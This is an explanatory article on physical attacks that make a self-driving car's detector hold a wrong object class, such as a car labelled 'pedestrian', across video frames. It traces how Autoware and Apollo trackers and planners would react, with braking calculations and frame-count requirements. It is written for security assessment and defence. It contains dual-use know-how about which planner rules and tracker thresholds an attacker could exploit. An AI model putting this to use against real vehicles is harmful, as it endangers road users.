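# Attacks that hold a wrong object class across video frames to change how a self-driving car drives

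## How a self-driving car classifies objects and acts on the result

A self-driving car has to turn sensor data into steering, acceleration and braking. In many designs, software finds each object in the camera's images, labels it as a car, a truck, a pedestrian or one of a few other classes, and passes the labelled objects to the software that plans the driving. The planning software uses the class because pedestrians and cars move differently and call for different behaviour. Someone who can make the software give an object the wrong class for long enough may be able to change how the car drives without touching the car. Security researchers call this a misclassification attack. In their standard example, a car stops on a highway because its software has mistaken the car in front for a person.

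### From camera frame to brakes

Suppose a self-driving car, the ego vehicle, follows another car along a highway. Its forward camera records video as a series of still images, or frames, commonly 30 a second. A neural network, the detector, processes every frame and outputs a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) represents the box by the coordinates of its centre (x, y), its height (h) and its width (w). For the car ahead, the output might be a wide box near the middle of the image, the class "car" and a confidence of 0.9.

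One frame's output carries no history. The tracker supplies it by linking boxes from successive frames into a track, the record of one object over time. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual method. For each existing track a Kalman filter, a standard procedure for estimating motion from noisy measurements, forecasts where the object's box should appear next. The tracker then pairs these forecasts with the newly detected boxes, mostly by how far they overlap. The common measure is intersection over union:

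IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

The overlap score between two boxes equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The tracker uses each matched box to correct the track's position and velocity, and the cycle repeats. Trackers also hold back new objects until they have appeared in several frames and keep known objects through short gaps, so an object that the detector falsely detects or misses for one frame usually has no effect on the driving.

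The prediction module then forecasts where each tracked object will go. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the module uses the tracked objects, the map and the surroundings to give each possible path a probability, according to Autoware's *Perception component design*. For the car ahead, the most likely path would be to stay in its lane. At some stage, the system must also convert boxes in an image into positions on the road. Some Autoware detectors do this with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and others estimate 3D positions from several cameras alone.

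Autoware's *Perception* specifies what the planner then receives for each object: an identifier, the probability that the object exists, its position, velocity and acceleration, its shape, its predicted paths, and a list of class labels with a probability for each. The twelve possible labels include car, truck, bus, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal and "unknown".

The planner combines these objects with the lane map, the traffic light states and the car's own motion to produce a trajectory, which is a path with speeds attached. Autoware's *Planning component design* gives a typical trajectory length of 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, and lists separate functions for following the vehicle in front, stopping for an obstacle and slowing for pedestrians at a crosswalk. The control software then works the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the trajectory.

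In a chain like this, the later stages do not go back to the image. If the detector labels the car ahead a pedestrian and the tracker keeps that label, the planner has to deal with a pedestrian moving at highway speed. As Man and colleagues point out, existing systems predict the class and the track separately, so no step compares the two. (The defence they propose adds that comparison.)

Autoware also gives its planner the lidar points that belong to obstacles, with no class attached, and uses them for emergency stops. A wrong class does not change these points, so they can still keep the car from hitting something, but they do not prevent it from braking for a pedestrian who does not exist.

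### Adversarial examples, patches and attackers

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. Classic examples are photographs with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. On the road, an attacker can rarely edit pixels and has little reason to keep the change invisible, since nobody inspects the camera's frames. Much of the driving research therefore uses adversarial patches, which are bounded areas with a computed pattern that the attacker prints, shows on a screen or projects onto a surface. These are evasion attacks, which manipulate the input to a trained network, unlike poisoning attacks, which plant malicious examples in its training data.

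A white-box attacker knows the design and parameters of the system under attack, while a black-box attacker does not and works from its outputs or from a similar system. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that many studies assume white-box access and that black-box versions of the attacks are usually weaker. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and computes a disturbance that passes its checks too.

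Untargeted and targeted attacks also differ in what counts as success. Let c be the true class of an object and c′ the class that the detector outputs under attack. An untargeted attack succeeds when c′ ≠ c. A targeted attack succeeds only when c′ = k, where k is a class the attacker chose beforehand. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not the reverse. This difference matters when reading published success rates, because an attack that makes the detector classify a car as a truck in 90% of frames may not change how the self-driving car drives. The attack in the highway example must make the detector output k = "pedestrian" in frame after frame.

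*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) draws a further distinction between model-level attacks, which make a network's output wrong, and system-level attacks, which make the vehicle break its safety or functional requirements. Many successful model-level attacks have no such effect on the vehicle. The paper's literature search returned 9,748 papers, of which 21 remained after filtering for venue and relevance. This ratio exaggerates the scarcity of work that follows an attack through to the vehicle's behaviour, because a broad search always returns many off-topic papers, but such work is clearly a small part of the field.

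### Four ways to falsify the car ahead

An attacker could hide the car ahead from the detector, which would likely cause a collision. The attacker could also make the detector report an object that does not exist, so that the self-driving car brakes for it. Or the attacker could make the detector assign the wrong class to the car ahead while still detecting it.

The fourth aim is to move the track. An attack by Jia and colleagues erases the true box of the car ahead and fabricates a similar one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track. The track picks up a false sideways velocity and keeps drifting after the detector has recovered. A parked car can appear to cut in, or a car in the lane can appear to leave it. On 20 video clips from a public driving dataset, the attack succeeded nearly every time when it disturbed three consecutive frames, compared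 with at most 25% for attacks aimed only at detection.

More recent attacks have the same aim but use other methods. In one case from *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the perceived position of another vehicle shifted by 0.42, 0.77 and then 1.16 metres over three frames, and the self-driving car gave up an attempt to overtake. The attack in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) needs no pattern. Two people walk in straight lines along a sidewalk at varying speeds until the tracker swaps an identity between them. The mixed-up motion history then points into the road, and the driving system brakes hard.

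Changing the class differs from all of these because it leaves most of the system's information correct. The detector still finds the car, the box is in the right place, and the track has the right speed. Lidar or radar would confirm that something is there. A check for vanished or invented objects would therefore find nothing wrong. Any harm has to come from what the prediction module and the planner do differently for the false class. Calling the car ahead a pedestrian is dangerous only if the planner treats pedestrians differently in that situation, whereas hiding the car is dangerous under almost any planner.

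Attacks that aim to change an object's class have been studied less than attacks with other aims. Apart from five papers on traffic signs, Zhang and colleagues list only one paper on camera patches that change an object's class, and they note that it examined only the detection layer. Their table gives the outcome of this attack as "unexpected driving decisions", whereas it gives "collision" or "braking" for other attacks.

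Changing an object's class can also disrupt its track. Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, another open-source system, both set up the tracker differently for different types of object and penalise a match between a track and a detection of another type. In a proof of concept on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker they used started a new track for the motorcycle and, after half a second, discarded the old one along with its history. The new track was too short for the prediction module, so the real car had no predicted path. They add that the outcome depends on how the tracker and predictor work.

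### An attacker outside the car

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. In Man and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants the car to give an existing object one particular wrong class. The attacker works physically, by altering the object or by interfering with a sensor, for instance with light or sound. Man and colleagues exclude access to the car's internal network, the CAN bus, because an attacker who had it could potentially take over the whole vehicle and would hardly need to fool a detector. They also assume that the car's own hardware and software are trustworthy. The attacker is white-box, with knowledge of the neural networks' parameters and access to the raw camera frames, and may be able to corrupt several sensors at once.

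The wrong class must also last over several consecutive frames to affect the car's decisions. Man and colleagues assume that the attacker can manage this, which is a sensibly cautious assumption for designing a defence. Anyone assessing a particular car has to treat whether an attacker can do so as an open question.

The highway example fits this model. The ego vehicle follows a car with a patch on its back. For a run of frames, the detector labels that car a person, the track takes on the class, and the planner brakes hard for a pedestrian in the lane. The traffic behind has no reason to expect a stop. Man and colleagues use this case to explain why a change from car to person would be severe, but they leave planning and actuation outside the scope of their work, so the braking is an inference. Their experiments measure wrong classes and how often their defence catches them.

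### Systems without an explicit class

All of this assumes a modular system, in which separate parts exchange outputs that an engineer can read. An end-to-end system uses a single model to map sensor inputs directly to control actions. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* that most systems rely on hand-coded perception outputs and engineered driving rules, while theirs learns from human driving. Their company, comma.ai, dates its first end-to-end models without lane lines or other hand-coded features to 2021 in its release note *openpilot 0.11*. The London company Wayve also turns sensor data straight into driving decisions, as Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026. Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

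Such a network probably still represents the difference between a car and a pedestrian internally. But it may have no label for an attacker to falsify, and no rule for pedestrians that an assessor could look up. Researchers therefore measure whether a lasting disturbance in the image changes the trajectory. *UniAda* (2026) attacks steering and acceleration together and reports its effect on steering in degrees. *Off the Rails* (2026) targets planners that score a set of candidate trajectories and pick one. The attack switches the choice from a safe candidate to an unsafe one. It had a 100% success rate on all four models tested, but collision rates ranged from 25.8% to 60.4%. *AD²* (2026) examines end-to-end systems in closed-loop tests, where the car's reaction changes what its camera records next, and finds that earlier work had rarely done so.

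Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, says "end-to-end" describes a way of training, so a car with an end-to-end network can still have separate modules. Waymo's own system is a hybrid whose components pass along learned numerical representations as well as explicit objects and semantic attributes, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Neither post explains how strongly an object's explicit class influences the trajectory. NVIDIA runs a classical system and a reasoning model side by side, and an arbitration layer chooses between their trajectories, according to Nikkei Business's report on the E2E Autonomous Driving Summit (2026). A wrong class could still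 affect such a car through the classical system.

### The order of an assessment

An assessor should therefore first find out whether the planner receives an explicit class and how that class changes the planner's output. A tester with access to the software can check this without an attack by writing "pedestrian" into the object list and seeing whether the planned speed changes. If it does not, the highway example does not apply to that car, even if an attack fools its detector. If it does, the assessor should find out how many consecutive frames the error must last, and then whether any known attack can hold the chosen class that long through that car's camera while both vehicles are moving.

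It is worth testing the whole car only after that, with its other sensors running and its reactions affecting what the camera records. Defences come last because the assessor has to test them against an adaptive attacker and see what the car does after an alarm. The same order helps in judging someone else's claim. From a high success rate on single frames, the assessor can answer part of the third question but none of the others.

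## Trace what a wrong class changes in the driving

An assessor can start by writing a false class into the object list. Man, Muller and colleagues did this with Baidu's Apollo in their 2022 paper, *Evaluating Perception Attacks on Prediction and Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*.

### Rewriting the label in Apollo

The researchers wrote a tool that intercepts the list of obstacles on Apollo's internal message channels and changes the class of a chosen vehicle to "pedestrian" before the prediction module and the planner read it. They ran Apollo in the LGSVL driving simulator with another vehicle ahead of the ego vehicle, driving straight in an adjacent lane. They repeated the simulation ten times on each of five maps, which covered highway and urban roads.

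In all cases, the ego vehicle drove on smoothly with the correct label but slowed down with the wrong one, because Apollo then predicted that the other vehicle would move into the ego vehicle's lane.

Man and colleagues traced this to the prediction module, which has separate models for vehicles and pedestrians. Apollo's vehicle model is a neural network trained only on vehicle data, and it receives only objects that the perception module has classified as vehicles. The models are separate because vehicles tend to drive fast and keep to a lane, while pedestrians are slow and can turn in any direction. As a result, the same recorded movement produces a different forecast if the label changes. In the researchers' illustration, the vehicle forecast runs along the lane, while the pedestrian forecast for the same vehicle wiggles from side to side. Autoware also separates its forecasting by class,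 according to the researchers, but they ran the experiment only on Apollo.

A wrong class alone, with position and speed left correct, can make Apollo slow down. This is weaker evidence for the standard highway example than it looks. The researchers don't report how hard or how long the car braked, and they list passenger comfort and fuel economy among the consequences, along with safety. The other vehicle was also in the next lane, where a forecast that strays sideways puts it in the ego vehicle's path. A car straight ahead is already in the path, and a forecast that strays sideways may even give the planner less reason to brake.

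Changing labels in software is also a more effective attack than any patch, and the researchers left attacks that succeed in only some frames to future work. Their tool changed the label after tracking. When Zhang and colleagues changed a label before tracking, the tracker started a new track and the car lost its predicted path. A real detector error in the Apollo scene might therefore change the driving differently, and only a test with a real disturbance in front of the camera can show whether it does.

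### Which objects Autoware follows and which it stops for

For a car straight ahead, the planner's rules matter more than the forecast. Autoware publishes its rules, so an assessor can read them before running anything. They are part of the rule-based planner, which is the default in Autoware 2.0 according to Autoware's *Planning launch files*. If an operator selects a learned planner instead, the modules described here do not produce the trajectory.

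The logic is easiest to see in an older module that handled all obstacles in one place. Autoware's *Obstacle Cruise Planner* describes three responses to an object near the ego vehicle's path, which the module tries in this order:

- Cruise: the ego vehicle follows the object at a safe distance. The object's class must be on the cruise list and, if the object is in the ego vehicle's path, its speed must be above a threshold.
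- Stop: the planner inserts a stop point, a place on the path where the planned speed is zero, at a set margin short of the object. The class must be on the stop list, and the object's speed along the path must be below a threshold.
- Slow down: the planner lowers the speed while passing close to the object. The class must be on the slow-down list. This response has no speed condition.

An earlier version of *Obstacle Cruise Planner* gives the default lists for the first two responses. Vehicles and unknown objects are on both the cruise list and the stop list. Everything else, including pedestrians, is only on the stop list.

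These rules seem to cover every correctly labelled object. The ego vehicle follows a moving car and stops for a standing one. It also stops for a pedestrian, because people walk more slowly than any sensible speed threshold. But a car labelled "pedestrian" and driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) has the wrong class for the cruise list and is too fast for the stop list, so the planner neither follows it nor stops for it.

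The speed condition in the filter rules out a stop, even though the same documentation describes the purpose of stop planning as keeping a distance from standing vehicles and from other objects, whether standing or moving. An assessor who read only that description would expect the car to stop.

The planner's reaction now depends only on the slow-down list. If the operator has put pedestrians on it, the planner calculates a speed from the sideways distance between the object and the path. For an object in the middle of the lane, this is the lowest speed in the settings, which could mean hard braking. If pedestrians are not on the list, the planner does not react to the misclassified car at all. The documentation gives no default for this list, so the assessor has to check the configuration files of the vehicle being assessed.

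### The same label in newer versions

Autoware has since split the old module into separate ones for cruising, stopping and slowing down. *Obstacle Cruise* still requires an object to have a class on the cruise list and a speed above the threshold. The stop rules have changed more, although in Autoware's *Obstacle Stop*, an early description of the separate stop module, an object still had to be slower than a threshold to get a stop point.

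The current Autoware documentation has dropped that general condition, and the treatment of fast objects now depends on a setting called `use_rss_stop`. With the setting on, the module calculates where the object ahead would come to rest if it braked at a constant rate, and places the stop point a margin short of that place. With the setting off, only slow objects get a stop point, as before. ROS Index's *autoware_motion_velocity_obstacle_stop_module package from autoware_core repo* has the same rules for release 1.10.0 of September 2026. Neither source gives the default for the setting. The documentation describes the function in terms of a leading vehicle, so an object labelled "pedestrian" may be treated differently, which is worth checking in the code.

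Autoware's *Road User Stop* describes another module to look for, one that stops the ego vehicle for pedestrians and cyclists on or near the road. By default it reacts to the classes pedestrian and bicycle, but not to motorcycles or unknown objects, and it looks for objects up to 1 m to the side of the ego vehicle's trajectory. Its documented filters set no upper limit on an object's speed, so a car travelling at highway speed and labelled "pedestrian" can trigger the module if an operator has switched it on. The documentation does not specify whether the module is on by default.

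Autoware's *Tuning planning* confirms that the cruise, stop and slow-down modules are all on by default in version 2.0. The stop module can also check the lidar points for obstacles regardless of class, but this check is off by default. It is on for the guide's test vehicle, a small one that drives around a university campus at 15 km/h. With the default settings, the stop module would not use the lidar points to detect a car that was off the lists because of its wrong label.

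### When the wrong class removes braking

Under Autoware's older rules, or the current ones with `use_rss_stop` off, a self-driving car that mislabels another car as "pedestrian" may fail to brake when it should. This may be more dangerous than needless braking, which is the usual worry about this error.

Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, 40 m apart, and the wrong label has removed the car ahead from both lists. The gap stays the same until the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, the gap shrinks by ½ × 5 × t² metres in t seconds, and the cars collide after 4 seconds. The car ahead is then still moving at 10 m/s, so the ego vehicle hits it at a relative speed of 20 m/s.

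The stop list would not help in time, because the collision happens before the car ahead is slow enough for the list to apply. This assumes a speed threshold near the one in Autoware's *Obstacle Stop Planner*, which describes an older planner that worked mainly from lidar points and switched from following to stopping when the object's speed fell below about 1 m/s.

This is a calculation from documented rules. A separate emergency braking system might step in, and the slow-down list for pedestrians might include the mislabeled car. An attacker would also find it hard to time the error to the moment the car ahead brakes. Still, an assessor who writes "pedestrian" into the object list and looks only for unexpected braking would record this planner as unaffected. The test should also include a car ahead that slows down while mislabeled.

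### How hard the ego vehicle would have to brake

Now suppose the planner does try to stop for the "pedestrian". If v is the ego vehicle's speed, d the gap and m the margin, the constant deceleration a that brings it to rest at the margin from the object's present position is

a = v² / (2(d − m))

At 30 m/s, with a gap of 40 m and a margin of 5 m, the required deceleration is 900 / 70, or about 12.9 m/s². That is 1.3 times the acceleration of gravity and more than ordinary road tyres can deliver. With a gap of 150 m, the required deceleration is 3.1 m/s², which any car can manage.

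The gap itself depends on how Autoware follows a car it has labelled correctly. *Obstacle Cruise* calculates the following distance as

d = v_ego · t + v_ego² / (2a_ego) − v_obj² / (2a_obj) + m

Here v_ego and v_obj are the speeds of the ego vehicle and of the car ahead, t is the time before the ego vehicle starts to brake, a_ego and a_obj are the assumed braking rates of the two cars, and m is again a margin. The car ahead also needs distance to stop, so the formula subtracts it. If both cars have the same speed and the same assumed braking rate, the two fractions cancel and only v_ego · t + m remains.

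*Obstacle Cruise* gives no default values. *Obstacle Stop Planner* has a formula of the same form and two sets of values, both with a 0.5-second delay and a 4 m margin. The emergency set assumes that both cars brake at 5 m/s², which gives a distance of 19 m at 30 m/s. The set for normal following assumes 1 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 1.5 m/s² for the car ahead, which gives 169 m at the same speed.

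The table applies the stopping formula to these gaps, with a 5 m stop margin. The last row uses 11.1 m/s (40 km/h), the default maximum speed in *Obstacle Stop Planner*.

| Speed of both cars | Gap | How the gap arises | Deceleration needed to stop for the "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 19 m | following formula, emergency values | 32.1 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | 40 m | 1.3 seconds behind the car ahead | 12.9 m/s² |
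| 30 m/s | 150 m | 5 seconds behind the car ahead | 3.1 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | 169 m | following formula, normal values | 2.7 m/s² |
| 11.1 m/s | 30 m | following formula, normal values | just under 2.5 m/s² |

Following a car and stopping for a pedestrian require very different braking from the same position. The ego vehicle can follow 40 m behind a moving car without braking, but it cannot physically stop in that distance for a pedestrian.

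### Stops that the planner cancels

When Autoware's stop module inserts a stop point, it calculates the deceleration needed to stop there and cancels the stop if that deceleration exceeds a limit. According to the documentation, this is because the package does not provide for sudden emergency braking.

The current pages give no number for this limit. *Obstacle Stop Planner* and *Road User Stop* both have a deceleration limit of 2.5 m/s², so that is a reasonable value to try. With it, the stop module would cancel every stop at 30 m/s in the table, because it would need a gap of 185 m to accept one. At 11.1 m/s, the normal following distance would be barely enough for it to accept the stop.

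The values come from different versions of Autoware, so the last row is not a prediction for a particular car. But the effect of speed does not depend on the exact values. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a cancelling rule protects a fast car from a false stop more than a slow one. With this rule, a false pedestrian is more likely to cause a full stop in town traffic than on a highway. When the rule cancels the stop, the car labelled "pedestrian" is still not on the cruise list, so the ego vehicle does not react to it.

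The `use_rss_stop` setting also softens the result, because the module plans around where the car ahead would come to rest if it braked. If that car is 40 m ahead and brakes at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s, it comes to rest 130 m ahead of the ego vehicle's current position. The ego vehicle then needs to brake at only 3.6 m/s², instead of 12.9 m/s², to stop 5 m short of that point. If the module assumes that the car ahead brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the ego vehicle needs just 2.1 m/s². As the car ahead keeps moving, so does its calculated stopping point, and the result resembles ordinary following. An attack that reliably produced the label "pedestrian" might then have little effect on the driving.

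The defaults of *Road User Stop* come closest to the standard example. By default, one setting suppresses sudden stops by limiting deceleration to 2.5 m/s². The setting that would let the module give up a stop it cannot complete within that limit is off. So the ego vehicle would start braking from 40 m even though it could not stop in time for a real pedestrian at that distance.

The ego vehicle would probably still not stop behind a car that keeps driving. If the module measures its margin from the object's present position, the stop point moves away at 30 m/s. After about 5 seconds of braking at the limit, the ego vehicle has slowed to 18 m/s and the gap has grown to almost 70 m. From then on it can stop in time without braking at the limit, so it brakes more and more gently. Assuming, for simplicity, that it always brakes just hard enough, it is down to roughly 12 m/s after 10 seconds.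 Slowing from 108 to 43 km/h in a highway lane is dangerous, but the wrong label has to last the full 10 seconds to cause it. If the car ahead is slowing in a queue, the stop point stays closer and a full stop is more likely.

### How long a stop outlasts its cause

Perception is unstable even without an attacker, and a planner that cancelled a stop as soon as a detection flickered would drive jerkily and sometimes dangerously. Autoware's stop module therefore keeps the closest object on the stop list for a set time after it disappears from the list, unless a new object that requires a stop has appeared. *Obstacle Stop Planner* has a default of 0.5 seconds for a similar function. *Road User Stop* keeps a lost pedestrian for 2 seconds, but takes an object into account after it has been present for only 0.1 seconds.

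These hold times could help an attacker. If the ego vehicle brakes at 2.5 m/s², a 2-second hold could take another 5 m/s off its speed after the label is correct again. A hold could also keep the ego vehicle braking through frames in which the attack fails. The documentation says the hold time is for objects that have disappeared from the list or left the detection area, but it doesn't say whether the hold also applies to a car that stays in view and gets its correct label back. A tester can find out by changing the label to "pedestrian" for half a second, changing it back, and measuring how long the braking continues.

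The tracker processes the detector's output and has its own rules for when a track changes class, so the 0.1 seconds are also not how long an attacker must fool the detector.

Once the ego vehicle has nearly stopped, the stop module keeps the previous stop point if the new one is close to it, so that measurement noise does not make the vehicle creep forward. This rule matters when a stationary car is labelled "pedestrian", but hardly at all in moving highway traffic.

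### Crosswalks and stationary cars

Some rules that depend on class apply only in particular places. Autoware's *Crosswalk* describes a module that can be set to yield to pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and unknown objects. The module estimates when the ego vehicle and the pedestrian would each reach the point where their paths meet. With the example values in the documentation, the ego vehicle stops unless it would reach that point more than 4 seconds before the pedestrian or more than 13 seconds after. If the crosswalk has a pedestrian light, the rule applies only while that light is green or its state is unknown.

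A 17-second window is wide enough that a car waiting near a crosswalk and labeled "pedestrian" could fall into it if its forecast path leads onto the crossing. Autoware's developers write that even without an attack, the perception software can mistake a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, and that the ego vehicle will stop suddenly if this happens just as it is about to pass. They offer an option to ignore newly appeared, stationary pedestrians at crosswalks with traffic lights. The module can also cancel a stop that needs too much braking, but only if the operator has enabled this.

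The opposite error, labelling a pedestrian as a car, is worse here. No setting makes the crosswalk module yield to an object labelled "car". The module can stop because of cars for other reasons, such as when parked vehicles may hide a pedestrian or a stationary car leaves no room beyond the crosswalk. But if the detector labels a person waiting at the kerb as a car, the module does not give way to them as a pedestrian. The stop module would still react to a mislabelled person standing in the lane, because its default list also includes vehicles, but by then the person has already stepped out. *Road User Stop* may also fail to stop if the class is wrong, according to its documentation. An assessor who tests only the change from car to pedestrian would miss these failures.

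The class also affects whether the ego vehicle drives around a stationary object. *Tuning planning* describes a module that can steer around obstacles within the limits of the lanes, with a separate on-off setting for each class. The setting for pedestrians is on by default, but *Tuning planning* turns it off for a campus vehicle so that the vehicle does not swerve around people. With that setting off, a broken-down car mislabelled "pedestrian" could hold up the ego vehicle, which would have driven around the car if it were labelled correctly.

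Autoware and Apollo may also react differently to the scene that Man and colleagues tested. Autoware can put a vehicle in the next lane on its cruise list if the vehicle seems about to cut in, but only if its class allows it, so a vehicle labeled "pedestrian" would be left off. However, the current stop module considers the future positions of objects beside the path, so it could still set a stop point if the vehicle is predicted to enter the self-driving car's lane. Which effect dominates depends on the settings and can't be inferred from the Apollo result.

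### What needless braking does on a highway

A false pedestrian on a highway is dangerous mostly because of the traffic behind. Suppose a driver follows the ego vehicle at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 m and needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the ego vehicle brakes to a standstill at 2.5 m/s², it travels another 180 m, and the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking at 2.7 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², close to what a good car can do on a dry road, the driver behind would need to brake at 10.9 m/s² and will almost certainly hit it. The severity of the attack therefore depends heavily on the planner's braking limit. Most drivers would cope with a gentle stop, but it can still cause a crash if the driver behind is looking at a phone or if the ego vehicle then stands in a fast lane.

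Cars have braked for no reason on real roads. The cases below involve faults, or suspected faults, in driver assistance systems on ordinary cars, mainly automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it detects an imminent collision. None of them was an attack, and the reports do not trace them to software mistaking a car for a pedestrian. They are evidence only of what happens on the road when a car brakes unexpectedly.

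In 2019 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was investigating the Nissan Rogue. More than 840 drivers had complained that its emergency braking activated with nothing ahead, and the agency had reports of 14 crashes and five injuries (Claims Journal, 2019). In March 2024 NHTSA opened a similar investigation into 250,712 Honda Insight and Passport cars after 46 complaints, including three reports of crashes or fires and two of injuries. The agency said inadvertent emergency braking can increase the risk of a collision (Insurance Journal, 2024).

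NHTSA later raised the Honda case to an engineering analysis, in which its staff examine the vehicles themselves, as TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* reported. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025), which appears to be the official record of that step, has the subject "Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking", an opening date of 17 January 2025 and a list of 106 complaint reports. Manufacturers have also had to recall cars for such faults. NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* covers a recent example and a lawsuit in which Subaru owners allege that their cars' assistance system can brake for no reason.

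However, NHTSA closed the largest of these investigations, a 2022 inquiry into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, on 2 July 2026. It cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

Nobody can calculate the danger of an attack from these numbers, because drivers who crashed are more likely to complain, many who felt a brief jolt never do, and the complaint counts do not show how hard each car braked. Still, the cases suggest that unexpected braking usually ends without a crash and occasionally injures someone. An attacker could make a crash or injury more likely by choosing a place with fast, dense traffic. The danger of a wrong class depends on how hard the car braked, for how long, and how fast it was still moving at the end, so an assessor needs to know more than that the car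 braked.

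## Work out how many frames the wrong class must last

The planner takes an object's class from its track, so a wrong label from the detector changes the driving only if it gets through the tracker. How many frames that takes depends on how the tracker treats detections that come and go and labels that change. Published figures for attacks on tracking range from one frame to more than 60, and most of them are for attacks that do something other than change a class. (An end-to-end system may have no tracker at all, and only tests of the whole car show how it reacts to a disturbance that comes and goes.)

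### How a tracker filters out errors

Two counters keep most single-frame detector errors from reaching the planner. The hit count H is the number of frames in which the detector must find a new object before the tracker creates a track for it. The reserved age R is the number of frames the tracker keeps a track that no detection matches.

Jia and colleagues take their main values from earlier work on tracking, which recommends H = 0.2 · fps and R = 2 · fps, where fps is the number of frames per second. At 30 frames a second, that makes 6 and 60 frames. Real systems usually use smaller values, so the researchers also tested H = 2 and R = 5. The recommended values correspond to 0.2 and 2 seconds, so at 15 frames a second they would be 3 and 30 frames. Anyone comparing frame counts from two papers should convert them to seconds first.

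The tracker that Jia and colleagues attacked matches boxes to tracks by overlap alone. Other trackers also compare class, size or appearance. If an attack makes the detector label a car "pedestrian", the matching rule determines whether that box continues the car's track or starts a new one.

### Why erasing a car takes 60 frames and moving it takes three

To make the car ahead vanish from the tracker's output, an attacker must make the detector miss it in R consecutive frames, because a single detection matches the track and restarts the count. With R = 60, an attack that fails in one frame out of 60 has a success rate of 59/60, or 98.3%, and still does not erase the car. Jia and colleagues base their requirement of more than 98% on this calculation. The best road result they cite is 72%, for a car moving at a constant 30 km/h.

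Attacks aimed only at detection still reached up to 25% in their tests because the ego vehicle sometimes turned while the object was missing, so the object no longer matched its track's forecast when it reappeared.

Their own attack, which pulls the track sideways with a false box, avoids the long wait. They call it tracker hijacking. If d is the true box, T the track's forecast, M the matching cost and λ the highest cost at which the tracker still accepts a match, the attacker looks for the shift δ that solves

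maximise M(d + δ, T) subject to M(d + δ, T) ≤ λ

Another condition keeps the false box close to the patch. The solution is the largest shift that the tracker will still accept. Once the track has drifted so far that the real box no longer matches it, the tracker keeps the false track for up to R frames and needs H frames to create a new track for the real car. With the recommended values, a phantom car lasts 2 seconds and the real one is missing for 0.2 seconds.

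Hijacking took two to three frames on average. A single frame was enough in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on how strongly the Kalman filter weighted new detections against its own forecast. Making a parked car appear to move into the lane took fewer frames than making a moving car appear to leave it, because the false velocity differed more from the true one. The researchers ran these tests digitally, on clips they had picked by hand from a random sample of 100. The tests therefore show how a tracker reacts to three bad frames, but not whether a printed patch on a moving car can produce them.

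The 98% figure applies to erasing an object, not to changing its class. An attack on the class leaves a box in the right place in every frame, so a tracker that ignores class when matching never starts counting towards R. The attacker needs either enough wrong labels to change the existing track's class or H detections to create a new track. Either can take far fewer than 60 frames.

### How a track gets its class

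The simplest tracker gives each track the label of its latest detection, so one wrong frame changes the class until the next correct frame. This tracker offers no protection, although the planner may still ignore an object that has only just appeared on one of its lists.

A tracker can also take a majority vote over the last N frames. With N = 15, eight wrong labels are enough, and they need not be consecutive. Eight frames last about a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second. If the vote covers the object's whole history instead, a car that has been in view for 10 seconds has 300 correct labels, and the attacker needs more than 300 wrong ones.

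In a probabilistic update, the track has a probability for each class, and every new label shifts these probabilities. MathWorks' tutorial *Introduction to Class Fusion and Classification-Aided Tracking* does this with Bayes' rule and the detector's confusion matrix, which records how often the detector gives each label to objects of each true class. *Add a class to track object classification* describes a Kalman filter that developers of Autoware.Auto, an older Autoware project, wrote for the same purpose.

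Trackers also differ in what they do when detections no longer include a class. An issue from the same project, *Decay the classification of a tracked object when classification is not observed*, describes tracks that kept the last class observed and proposes slowly returning them to "unknown". Without this decay, a wrong class would stay until another label replaced it.

All of these methods assume that the mislabelled box matches the existing track. In the MathWorks tutorial this depends on a weight w between 0 and 1:

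overall cost = (1 − w) · motion cost + w · class cost

With w = 0, a box in the right place continues the track whatever its label. As w rises, a "pedestrian" box becomes less likely to match a car's track. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) uses a matching method from a tracker that long led a public driving benchmark. The method's first round takes class into account, and detections that remain unmatched can start new tracks. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a wrong label will relabel the existing track.

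### What Autoware does with a changed class

In Autoware, the answer is in a grid of ones and zeros. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* gives the default grid, which specifies the detections that may update each type of track. The order of the classes follows from an earlier version of Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*. Together they give these rules:

| Label of the detection | Can it update a car's track? | Can it update a pedestrian's track? |
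|---|---|---|
| Car, truck, bus or trailer | Yes | No |
| Motorcycle, bicycle or pedestrian | No | Yes |
| Unknown | No | No |

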